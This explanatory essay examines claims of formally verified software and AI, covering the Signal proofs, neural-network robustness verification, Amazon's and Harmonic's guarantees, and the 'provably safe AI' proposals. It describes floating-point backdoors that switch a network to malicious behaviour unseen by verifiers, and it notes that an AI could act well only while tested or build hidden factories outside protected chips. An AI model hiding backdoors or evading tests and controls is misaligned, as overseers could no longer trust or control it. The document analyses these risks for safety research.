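Leaving out key generation is a serious gap, because a proof that nobody can work out a key normally assumes that the key was random. In 2008 the makers of Debian, a version of Linux, discovered that a change two years earlier had badly weakened its random number generator. The generator could produce only about 33,000 different keys of any given type and size, so an attacker could try them all. A proof about how a program uses its keys would still have been valid. There is no sign of a similar problem in Signal, but the theorem wouldn't rule one out.

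The proofs also depend on assumptions about the cryptography, and Chaudhuri and colleagues used two standard ways of making them. A *symbolic* proof treats an encrypted message as a locked box. The attacker can block, copy, reorder and resend boxes, but can't open one without its key. A *computational* proof is more realistic. It treats the attacker as a program with limited time, and typically ends with an inequality such as

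chance of breaking the handshake ≤ chance of solving hard problem 1 + chance of solving hard problem 2 + a tiny remainder.

If both problems are hard, the right-hand side is close to zero, so the handshake is secure. If somebody finds a quick way to solve one of them, the right-hand side rises to about 1. The theorem is still true, since no probability exceeds 1, but it no longer guarantees any security.

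DeepMind has published two figures for the length of the proofs. Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement gives "over three million lines", while the technical paper of the same date gives about 6.5 million, which is consistent with the announcement. A more useful number is the 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the proofs rest on. Printed at 50 lines a page, the proofs would fill 130,000 pages and the trusted part about 520. It would take a human reader or a good test to find a mistake in those 520 pages like the wrong rounding constant in libcrux.

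One of the team's tests addresses this worry. According to *WIRED*'s account, quoted in Schneier (2026), *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, the researchers ran the system on older versions of Signal with known faults, and it identified the faults and showed that those versions could not be verified. The specifications therefore reject at least some insecure code, which a vacuous specification could never do. Like Ma and colleagues' use of faulty Python code, the test works only for the kinds of fault people already know about.

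The coverage ranged from excellent to careless, sometimes within a single article. *WIRED*'s headline presented the work as a proof that the protocol was secure, but the passage that Schneier quotes refers to "a number of the Signal protocol's key cryptographic guarantees" and to "the portions" that DeepMind looked at. In Tom's Hardware, the subheading of Ferreira's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (2026) called a mathematical proof "one heck of a security blanket". VPNLab, a site that reviews privacy software, put separate lists of what was and wasn't verified near the top of its article. Newzroom dot Africa had the best headline, *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security specifications* (2026). It leaves out the harness, but the word "specifications" makes clear what the code was checked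 against.

### Sixteen fixes from a couple of prompts

Some announcements are a single social media post. In September 2026 Tolmach and Klaus discussed one by Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Cherny had told the model Opus 5.5 to write a formal description of another Anthropic product, a toolkit for building AI agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed bug fixes, including some for *race conditions*, errors that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order.

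According to Tolmach and Klaus, Cherny claimed that the model had found bugs, and they accept that the bugs were real. Some people who replied took the post to mean that software could now be verified by typing a prompt. Others dismissed the exercise as play-acting. Both groups had confused finding bugs with showing that there are no more. Writing a formal description can expose mistakes even if nobody completes a proof, as Praxis found decades ago. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that such a run doesn't yet answer the question "is this code correct?". They are right, though the conclusion also suits them, because they work for a company that sells more thorough verification.

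### Where the conditions get lost

| Case | What people had proved | What the makers said | What advertisements or headlines said |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | The top two of four descriptions agree; part of the next link | The gate-level designs conform to the specification | A proven correct design |
| Little Bird | Separation between programs, no memory errors in some code, and some properties of the design | Invulnerable to large classes of attack | Hacker-proof code |
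| 123 libraries | No crash at 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 MB, on a modelled machine | Code needs proofs that it is free of bugs; then the exact scope and limits | 123 libraries verified |
| Signal | Four kinds of security property of a small program, if the cryptography holds | Verification of Signal's "core cryptographic protections" | A protocol proved secure |

The proofs in the last two rows are far more extensive than VIPER's, and their makers describe them much more honestly. Cullyer and Pygott claimed a complete chain that didn't exist, whereas Anthropic and Google DeepMind published their conditions alongside their results. Keles, who is otherwise harsh about the phrase "formally verified", credits both companies with stating their limits and what readers have to trust.

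Journalists had a precedent for the short versions in DeepMind's own announcement, titled *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*. That title omits both the property that was verified and the small program. Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, used nearly the same words to title his post. Anyone who reads only titles would get much the same impression from DeepMind, Schneier and the press. A company that wants accurate headlines could start by naming the property in its own titles.

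The harm an imprecise headline can do depends on who relies on it. A Signal user who believes the whole protocol is proved secure probably behaves no differently, because Signal was already a sensible choice. An engineer who puts one of the 123 libraries into a medical device and skips the usual tests because of a headline could endanger patients. VIPER's advertising was aimed at buyers like this engineer.

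### What the label means to people who don't write software

This discussion assumes that readers take "verified" to mean more than it does, which is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Carreira, in *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification*, found no earlier research on how verification affects people's use of software and proposed a series of studies to investigate it. The resulting work is about password managers.

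Carreira describes the first study in a doctoral symposium paper. In it, 15 people compared a plain version of a password manager with one that had icons marking its formally verified features, with brief explanations. In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira and Mendes (2025) reported a follow-up survey-style experiment on 200 people and concluded that users see formal verification as desirable.

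The second version in the first study both claimed verification and had reassuring icons, while the plain version had neither. People might have responded just as warmly to an icon that meant "extensively tested". To separate the effect of the claim from that of the icons, researchers would have to show a third version with equally attractive icons for another kind of quality check.

The first study's small sample is another limitation. Even if all 15 participants had agreed about something, up to about 18% of the population they came from could plausibly disagree. The second study's figures are much more precise, because a percentage from 200 people is typically accurate to within about seven points if the sample is representative. But both studies rely on what people say they would use, and many people who approve of password managers have never installed one. We also can't safely assume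 that the results apply to other products. People considering a password manager are already thinking about theft, while someone who hears that a car is provably safe, or that a chatbot's answers are guaranteed, has different fears and knows different things about how the product can fail.

The studies also came out of PassCert, a project to build a verified password manager and find ways to explain its verified properties to users, so the researchers had reason to hope that people would like the idea. Carreira and Mendes begin by saying that formal verification can prove the absence of errors "with the same certainty as mathematicians proving theorems". This closely follows the summary under *Quanta*'s 2016 headline "Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed", but *Quanta* limited the claim to "certain programs". Study participants can hardly be expected to add that limit themselves if specialists leave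 it out.

People can want verified software without understanding what the label covers. For instance, researchers connected with PassCert proved that a password generator's output obeys the rules a user has chosen, such as including at least one digit. A password manager could have that property and still store every password in an unprotected file. An informative experiment would show people a label for this one verified feature, then ask whether the program could still lose their passwords to a thief, a fake website or a forgotten laptop. The proportion who answered "no" would be the first real measurement of how often people misread the label.

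## What do "verified" and "guaranteed" mean when said of a neural network or chatbot?

Nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly those photographs that show a cat, though it is easy to write one for "the password contains a digit". People train neural networks for tasks like recognising cats. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Researchers usually cannot prove that a network is functionally correct, because there is no specification to prove it against, so they prove narrower properties.

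### The same label for every nearby picture

The property they have studied most is *robustness*. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, explain that a network may give very different answers to two images that people can't tell apart. For an image x and a small number ε, a verifier therefore tries to prove

for all x′, if ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, then label(x′) = label(x).

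Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any colour value in the image. If ε is 2/255, an attacker may change every colour value by up to 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which hardly anyone would notice. Researchers call the set of permitted images the ε-ball around x.

The property requires only that the label stay the same, whether or not it is correct. A network can therefore be robust while mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A network that labels every picture "cat" is robust on every input, for any ε, just as the program that always returned an empty list met the first specification for sorting.

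The ball is also tiny compared with ordinary variation. Moving the camera slightly, waiting until evening or putting a sticker on the sign changes many colour values by far more than 2. Researchers can instead define the permitted changes as camera movements, but proofs about those are hard too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

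A verifier can't try every image in the ball, so it calculates limits on what the network can output. Suppose a toy network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term is between 0 and 1, so adding their upper limits gives 2, which is too high for the proof. But x can't be positive and negative at once. If the verifier checks the ranges from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1 separately, one term is zero in each range, so the sum is at most 1 and the proof succeeds. The best current tools combine better ways of calculating limits with many such splits. The number of cases can double with every neuron (a unit like max(0, x)), so a verifier may run out of time before proving a true property.

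### Certified accuracy

*Certified accuracy* is the percentage of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. A network that always answers "cat" is robust because its answer never changes, but its certified accuracy is only 10% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten equally common categories, because only a tenth of the pictures are cats.

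Kaulen trained six networks to be easy to certify, then ran a leading verifier on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are four of the results:

| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct labels | Certified | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
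| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories), 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Certified accuracy is a lower limit, since some of the images on which the verifier ran out of time may also be robust. The true figure is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the first network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one. The wide network may therefore be more robust, although its certified accuracy is lower. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports an even wider range for some small text models. The method certified nothing when an attacker could swap in synonyms, and the models' true robust accuracy was somewhere between 0% and about 50%.

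The guarantee covers only the test images. For a new photograph, 66% is an estimate, and it is reasonable only if the photograph resembles the test images. Someone could run the verifier on the new photograph, but the result would not show whether its label was right. Certification also comes with lower accuracy. Good ordinary networks label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the standard network for changes of 8/255 labels 57% correctly.

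### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a system that advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a tool that could prove properties of these networks.

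One property covers the case where another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead of the drone and approaching, with both flying at more than 290 metres per second. The network must not advise "clear of conflict", so advising a turn in either direction satisfies the property. But if the aircraft are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. The sharpest turn the system can advise, 3 degrees per second, would move the drone only about 7 metres sideways in that time. Proving the property therefore rules out absurd advice, but it can't establish that the advice prevents a collision.

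The properties leave out much of what it takes to prevent a collision. The sensors have to measure the distance correctly, the computer has to select the right one of the 45 networks, and the autopilot has to follow the network's advice. Each property covers a single moment, but the advice also has to work as a sequence over many seconds, whatever the other aircraft does.

Some of the original proofs took days. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The property held in 139 and failed in 47. The failures are less alarming than they sound, because 39 concern a rule that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A network that breaks this rule may advise a needless turn. Six more come from testing two properties on three networks that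 Katz and colleagues had left out.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 without a wrong answer. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result for α,β-CROWN |
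|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to between one and all of an image's pixels | 18 of 18 proved |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | Same label after changes of up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved |
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Right label for a range of rewordings | 418 proved, 662 refuted |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGG-16, yet many of their verification problems remained unsolved. Today's chatbots are also transformers, but with billions of parameters or more. Memory is another obstacle. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that standard tools need to hold all the relevant matrices on a single graphics processor, and adapts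 methods for spreading the work over several.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would have got the same score. ACT may be exceptionally good at these problems, but this result doesn't show it. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. These verifiers are large programs, and the competition doesn't yet require them to produce proofs that a small separate program could check, as Lean's kernel does. The organisers hope to require this eventually. Until then, anyone who relies on a "verified" network has to trust the whole verifier.

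The sentence classifiers come closest to chatbots. One of them recognises when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns a sentence and many rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label throughout the smallest box that contains all those lists. A new rewording could fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

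For larger language models, proofs cover internal parts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of early layers of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, not of the text it generates. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't settle what to prove about a chatbot, because nobody has a formula for "this answer is harmless", just as nobody has one for "this is a cat".

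### When the machine rounds

Most of these proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Computers store fractions approximately, in a format called floating point, and round after every step, so the order of the steps can matter. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, and therefore

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

Jia and Rinard used rounding to defeat a proof of robustness:

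1. They dimmed an ordinary image until the verifier could only just prove that the network was robust there.
2. They used the verifier to find the image in the ball that came closest to getting a different label.
3. They made random changes of less than a millionth to that image until rounding errors tipped it over.

The researchers found an image inside the ball that the running network labeled differently, although the verifier had reported that no such image existed. Rounding depends on how the network is run, so they had to search separately for each way of running it.

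This is unlikely to happen by accident, because the image has to be extremely close to the boundary between two labels. Engineers could also rule it out by proving that the winning score always leads by more than the rounding error. But a dishonest supplier can build a network that magnifies the error. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added neurons to a network that reads handwritten digits. These neurons calculate sums like the one above, and the result switches the network between normal and malicious behaviour.

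In one software set-up, one of these networks labelled 98.11% of the test digits correctly when the computer processed them ten at a time, but 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. Six of the ten verifier configurations that Szász and colleagues tested missed this backdoor. All ten missed a backdoor triggered by the number format and another triggered by a rarer order of addition.

As with OCaml's integers, the proof is about a mathematical model whose arithmetic differs from the machine's. One remedy is to verify the network for a particular machine, with a fixed number format and order of operations, but the proof then doesn't cover other machines. Jia and Rinard suggest instead using networks that calculate with whole numbers, which avoids floating-point rounding.

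### Guarantees with a probability attached

*Randomised smoothing* works on networks too large for exact verification, because it only needs to run them. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published the standard version in 2019. The program adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. If that label would win with probability p, which is above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the program returns the same label for every image within a distance of

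R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. This is a straight-line distance, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, it allows a change of about 3/255 to each.

Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the program estimates it from perhaps 100,000 noisy copies and uses a cautious figure that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. The certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If it is correct, the guarantee covers every change within R, including the worst one an attacker can find. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the original network. *CertMoE* (2026) applies smoothing to "mixture of experts" language models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text.

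*Conformal prediction* guarantees a minimum chance that a list of possible answers includes the correct one. Suppose a hospital has 99 scans with known diagnoses that the network didn't train on. The hospital records how improbable the network rated each scan's true diagnosis and ranks these values from lowest to highest. For a new scan, the program lists every diagnosis that the network rates no more improbable than the 90th value. If the new scan comes from the same source as the others, its true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being on the list.

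Unlike robustness, conformal prediction offers a guarantee about the right answer, but only on average across patients. The guarantee would still hold if the list included the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients with common diseases and only 45% of the one in ten with rare ones. It no longer applies if the hospital buys a different scanner or starts seeing different patients. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) includes conformal prediction in its survey of formal methods, but as a boundary case outside the strict textbook definition.

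Such differences are easy to miss in the competition's results. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for violations and reports that the property holds if all the outputs it finds are acceptable. Its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound". The results list 204 of them under "Verified", alongside the proofs.

### Filters for programs that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. This is risky with a real robot, so "provably safe" reinforcement learning usually puts a filter, often called a *shield*, between the program and the machine. The shield checks each action the program proposes against a *world model*, a mathematical description of the surroundings. If the action could lead to a state from which harm is unavoidable, the shield replaces it with a safe one.

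Suppose a warehouse robot must not hit a wall, and the world model assumes that it can always brake at 1 metre per second squared. Travelling at 2 metres per second, it needs 2 metres to stop. The shield allows an action only if the robot will still have room to stop afterwards. If the robot starts with enough room, it has enough after every step, so in the model it never hits the wall.

This proof holds even if the learner is a huge, badly trained network that nobody could verify, but only if the world model is accurate. If the floor is wet and the robot brakes more weakly than the model assumes, it can hit the wall, just as Mobileye's safe distance can fail if its braking figure is wrong. The shield also can't protect a person whom the world model leaves out.

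Engineers can also prove safety without a filter by verifying the controller and the world model together, but the result still depends on how accurate the world model is. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network stabilises a drone, and a second small network, trained to imitate the physics, computes the drone's motion. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the rest. Those 68 proofs are about the imitated physics, so how far they apply to a real drone depends on how accurate the imitation is. Some proposals for making advanced AI safe would need world models of far more complicated surroundings.

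### Amazon's "up to 99%"

Chatbots sometimes make things up, or "hallucinate", and some companies sell formal methods as a remedy. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers one such product, Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "a verifiable proof" that a chatbot's response is accurate. When the product went on general sale, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) instead advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) repeats both phrases.

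Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock turn a customer's document, such as a staff handbook, into logical rules. When a chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into the same logical terms, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, which reproduces an AWS post, describes the results as "formally verified, auditable artifacts".

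Suppose the handbook allows parental leave for full-time staff "after a year's service". The rule might become

full-time and months of service ≥ 12 → eligible.

An employee writes that she joined two years ago and went full-time in March. If the translation records 24 months of service, the solver proves that she is eligible. But if the company counts only full-time months, that answer is wrong, even though every step of the proof is valid.

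A valid proof always holds, so the errors must come from somewhere else, presumably mostly from translation. "Up to" also means that 99% is the best case. The figure doesn't show how many wrong answers get through, which buyers need to know. Suppose there are 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. A checker that recognises 99% of the correct answers might let through 1 of the wrong ones or 50. If it let through 50, more than 5% of the answers it approved would be wrong.

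The product also judges correctness against the customer's own document. AWS's user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, accurately describes it as checking text "against policies you define". If the handbook is out of date, an answer that agrees with it will pass. *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with Automated Reasoning checks* (2025), an AWS post that appears on HKU SPACE AI Hub, states that automated reasoning can't handle ambiguous situations and doesn't suit subjective decisions. The product could still be very useful for clear rules about leave or refunds, but "provable assurance" is misleading because the part most likely to fail has no proof.

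### Harmonic's "hallucination-free" mathematics

Harmonic makes Aristotle, which solved the easier version of Erdős problem 124. In July 2025 Harmonic launched Aristotle as an app and called it "the only AI model built from the ground up to be hallucination-free". Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, limited the guarantee to "quantitative reasoning domains", according to Dataconomy's *Harmonic's new AI aims to solve math without errors* (2025). In a later, undated post, *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance*, Harmonic writes of "provable accuracy" and of generating code "that doesn't require human verification".

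Harmonic has a stronger case than AWS, because Lean checks every step of a long argument. Unless Lean has a bug, it will reject any invalid formal proof Aristotle produces, whereas ordinary chatbots often present invalid English proofs as valid. But according to Harmonic's *One month in*, Aristotle translates the user's problem from ordinary language into Lean, proves the Lean version, and gives the answer in both Lean and English. Lean doesn't check the translation of the problem or the translation of the answer. If each is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right only about 96% of the time, even if every proof is valid.

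Olympiad problems are short and precise, and a mathematician can read the Lean statement of one and catch a mistake. The claim about code is much harder to defend, because even if nobody has to verify the code, someone still has to check that its specification describes what the code should do.

Claims about the world are even harder to translate. To check "unemployment has fallen", someone must choose a period, a population and a measure, and decide whether later revisions to the data count. Kekatos and colleagues examined 121 works relevant to formal methods in fact-checking and found none that formally specifies how to put a claim into checkable form. If a chatbot's translation of a claim differs from the reader's understanding of it, a valid proof can still leave the reader with a false belief.

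"Verified" can also refer to where an answer came from, not whether it is correct. Srinivasan, Youell and Zhang (2026) present DeepProve, a system for proving that an answer came from a specified language model. This is useful to customers who suspect a cloud company of substituting a cheaper model. If the specified model hallucinates, DeepProve can still prove that the false answer came from that model.

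## What do advocates of "provably safe AI" claim, and how far does the case hold?

Some researchers want to prove that AI systems far more capable than people will not cause a catastrophe. Two proposals for doing this appeared within a year of each other. People often treat them as one, partly because the two researchers who wrote the first also signed the second.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only path to controllable *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a guarantee that can limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out, and they present their approach as one of several lines of research worth pursuing.

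### Chips that demand a proof

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, want to surround AI with machines that do nothing without a proof. Their plan has three steps:

1. Use AI to discover useful knowledge and methods.
2. Have AI turn these into ordinary code, with a proof attached that the code meets a specification.
3. Build chips and operating systems that refuse to run powerful code without such a proof.

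Code of this kind is called *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in 1998 for much simpler properties. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the rule to other dangerous equipment. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. The design software, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage.

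The plan is attractive because nobody has to trust the AI. It may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro say a chip like this could no more run forbidden code than a perpetual-motion machine could exist.

Comparing the chips to gravity overstates the protection they offer. Unlike gravity, which applies everywhere, a chip blocks forbidden code only where somebody has installed it, and only as long as it behaves as its mathematical description predicts.

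Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the powerful AI systems people use will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They think neural networks are better than other programs at learning but not at running what they have learned, so verified code could replace a trained network without losing performance. They acknowledge that an AI might need to be an AGI before it could explain its own knowledge as code, which could be too late, so they suggest using other AI tools to extract the code from the network instead. So far, the proofs about language models described earlier cover only internal parts of small models.

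### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues don't require anybody to replace the neural network or even to understand it. The AI proposes an action, and the action goes ahead only if a separate check shows that it is safe enough. This works like the shield on the warehouse robot, but with much more ambitious versions of three components:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
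- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues note that they mean "safety" in the broad sense, not the logicians' one. They also exclude open-ended goals that an AI could never finish satisfying.
- The *verifier* produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model contains K and the safety specification states R, so the proof would reach beyond the program to the world as described. In a simple case, the theorem would be

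for every world model W in a set 𝒲, Pr_W(the AI violates S) ≤ δ,

where S is the specification, δ is the highest acceptable risk and Pr_W is the probability according to W.

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir. S could be "the water doesn't overflow the dam in the next 30 days", δ could be one in a million, and 𝒲 could contain a range of models of rainfall and of how the gates respond. The theorem would then establish that under every one of these models, the chance of an overflow is at most one in a million. If a landslide falls into the reservoir and none of the models includes landslides, the theorem doesn't apply.

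Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Low level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
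| Specification | Plain language interpreted by an opaque AI | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Tests that would cover every case if they ran for ever | A sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider the low levels in this table inadequate, but their definition of a "guaranteed safe" system allows an *asymptotic* guarantee, in which an estimate gets closer to the truth the longer a computer works on it. After any finite time, such an estimate may still be badly wrong. They state that strong guarantees need one of the top three levels of verifier, all of which give a definite bound after a finite amount of work. Anyone told that a system is "guaranteed safe" in their sense therefore has to ask which level its makers reached.

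They also show how doubt about the world model weakens the result. Suppose somebody has proved that the AI obeys the specification for n steps, and the chance that the world model is wrong at any step is at most ε. Then the AI should obey it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million and the AI takes one step a second, this is about 92% after a day but only 7% after 30 days. The true probability may be much higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how long an AI may run before somebody verifies it again, and shutting it down or switching to a backup if observations start to contradict the model.

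The value of ε has to come from experience of the world, which may be a poor guide here because an AI that searches thousands of plans for one that passes the check will favour plans that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar effect on specifications, where a measure that usually correlates with harm may stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it.

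### The argument for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro's case, with the assumptions it needs, comes to six claims:

1. A sufficiently capable AI, or a person using one, will eventually find any way of causing catastrophic harm that exists.
2. If no proof of a system's safety exists, there is a way to make it cause harm.
3. If somebody has proved a system safe, there is no such way.
4. People can define "safe" and describe the relevant part of the world accurately enough.
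5. People or AI systems can find the proofs at an acceptable cost.
6. Everyone who runs powerful AI will use equipment that demands the proofs.

Advocates use claims 1 to 3 to argue that nothing less than proof is enough, and they need claims 4 to 6 to show that proof is achievable.

The claim about capable adversaries is the most persuasive. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable AI might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. In 2024, one of Omohundro's main replies to sceptics was that engineers have managed without proofs so far but have never faced opponents like those expected in the next decade. The prospect of such opponents is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that they can be produced. Capable adversaries also make proofs less reliable,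 because they look for whatever the assumptions leave out. Random bit flips in memory are rare, for example, but a Rowhammer attacker causes them on purpose.

Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim that an unprovable system must have a flaw on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem. According to the theorem, anything true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if safety can't be proved, some situation that fits the axioms is unsafe, but it may not be the real one. For example, if engineers describe a bank vault's door and lock but forget to mention its walls, they can't prove that burglars will stay out. Their description also fits a vault with no walls, even if the actual vault has strong ones.

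The argument works better for a computer when engineers have described all its states and every possible change between them. Then either the computer can reach a forbidden state or there is a proof that it can't, even if the only proof is a list of every state it can reach. That list might be impossibly long, because the number of possible states for a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2.4 billion digits. Omohundro proposes designing systems so that short proofs exist, instead of trying to verify arbitrary existing programs. This is sensible, and seL4 shows that it can work.

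A proof of safety does not rule out every attack if its axioms are false. If engineers assume that nobody can drill through a vault's walls, they can prove that burglars will stay out, even though a burglar with a drill could get in. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

Tegmark and Omohundro's remedy is hardware that has its own proofs and erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. They would like a proof that the hardware detects "every physically possible attack", which they list as a challenge for future research. They also note that an attacker could trigger the self-protection on purpose to disable the machine.

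The claim that everyone will use such equipment is political. One of Omohundro's critics suggested that a hostile AI could build its own hidden factories, beyond the reach of any protected chip. Omohundro agreed that hiding was potentially a huge problem. The final state he hopes for requires all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the time before that to be the most dangerous.

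### Can anyone describe the world well enough?

Most of the dispute is about whether people can define safety and model the world. In 2024, Andrew Dickson gave one of the most detailed critiques, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that no existing system captures drones, diseases or people precisely enough for strong guarantees.

Dickson compared the proposals with NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool on the landing software, but the tool checked the program's internal design, not whether the spacecraft would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed. According to an analysis he cited, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of it.

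Dickson thought biology would be far harder. In 2022 researchers simulated an unusually simple cell of about two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and predicting precisely what a new virus would do to it might mean simulating years. A simulation also needs accurate starting data. In 2024 researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

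Dalrymple and colleagues mentioned this problem in a footnote. They wrote that even a perfect model of physics can't be used to determine whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells. They proposed inferring such facts from observations and allowing cautiously for uncertainty. Dickson complained that obtaining the starting data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling, and deserves more than a footnote.

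Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete account of the forces at work in everyday life, and that engineers have simpler models for fluids, materials and circuits. Even if he is right about the physics, people can't calculate a cell's behaviour from it. The simpler models also rely on measurements at every stage, as another participant in the discussion objected. His stronger point is that engineers can design a lock or a chip to be simple enough to prove things about, but that doesn't extend to things people don't design, such as the human body.

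Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, objected that the approach moves the problem into the world model instead of solving it. To prove that a chatbot's advice won't harm anyone, researchers would need to predict what people will do with the advice, and doing that reliably may be as hard as making the chatbot safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and gave three answers, one of which is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. This is right, but the guarantee weakens as the model includes more uncertainty. To allow for human behaviour, for instance, they suggest listing everything each person might do and requiring the specification to hold in every case. If the list for a chatbot's users is realistic, hardly any useful answer will meet the specification.

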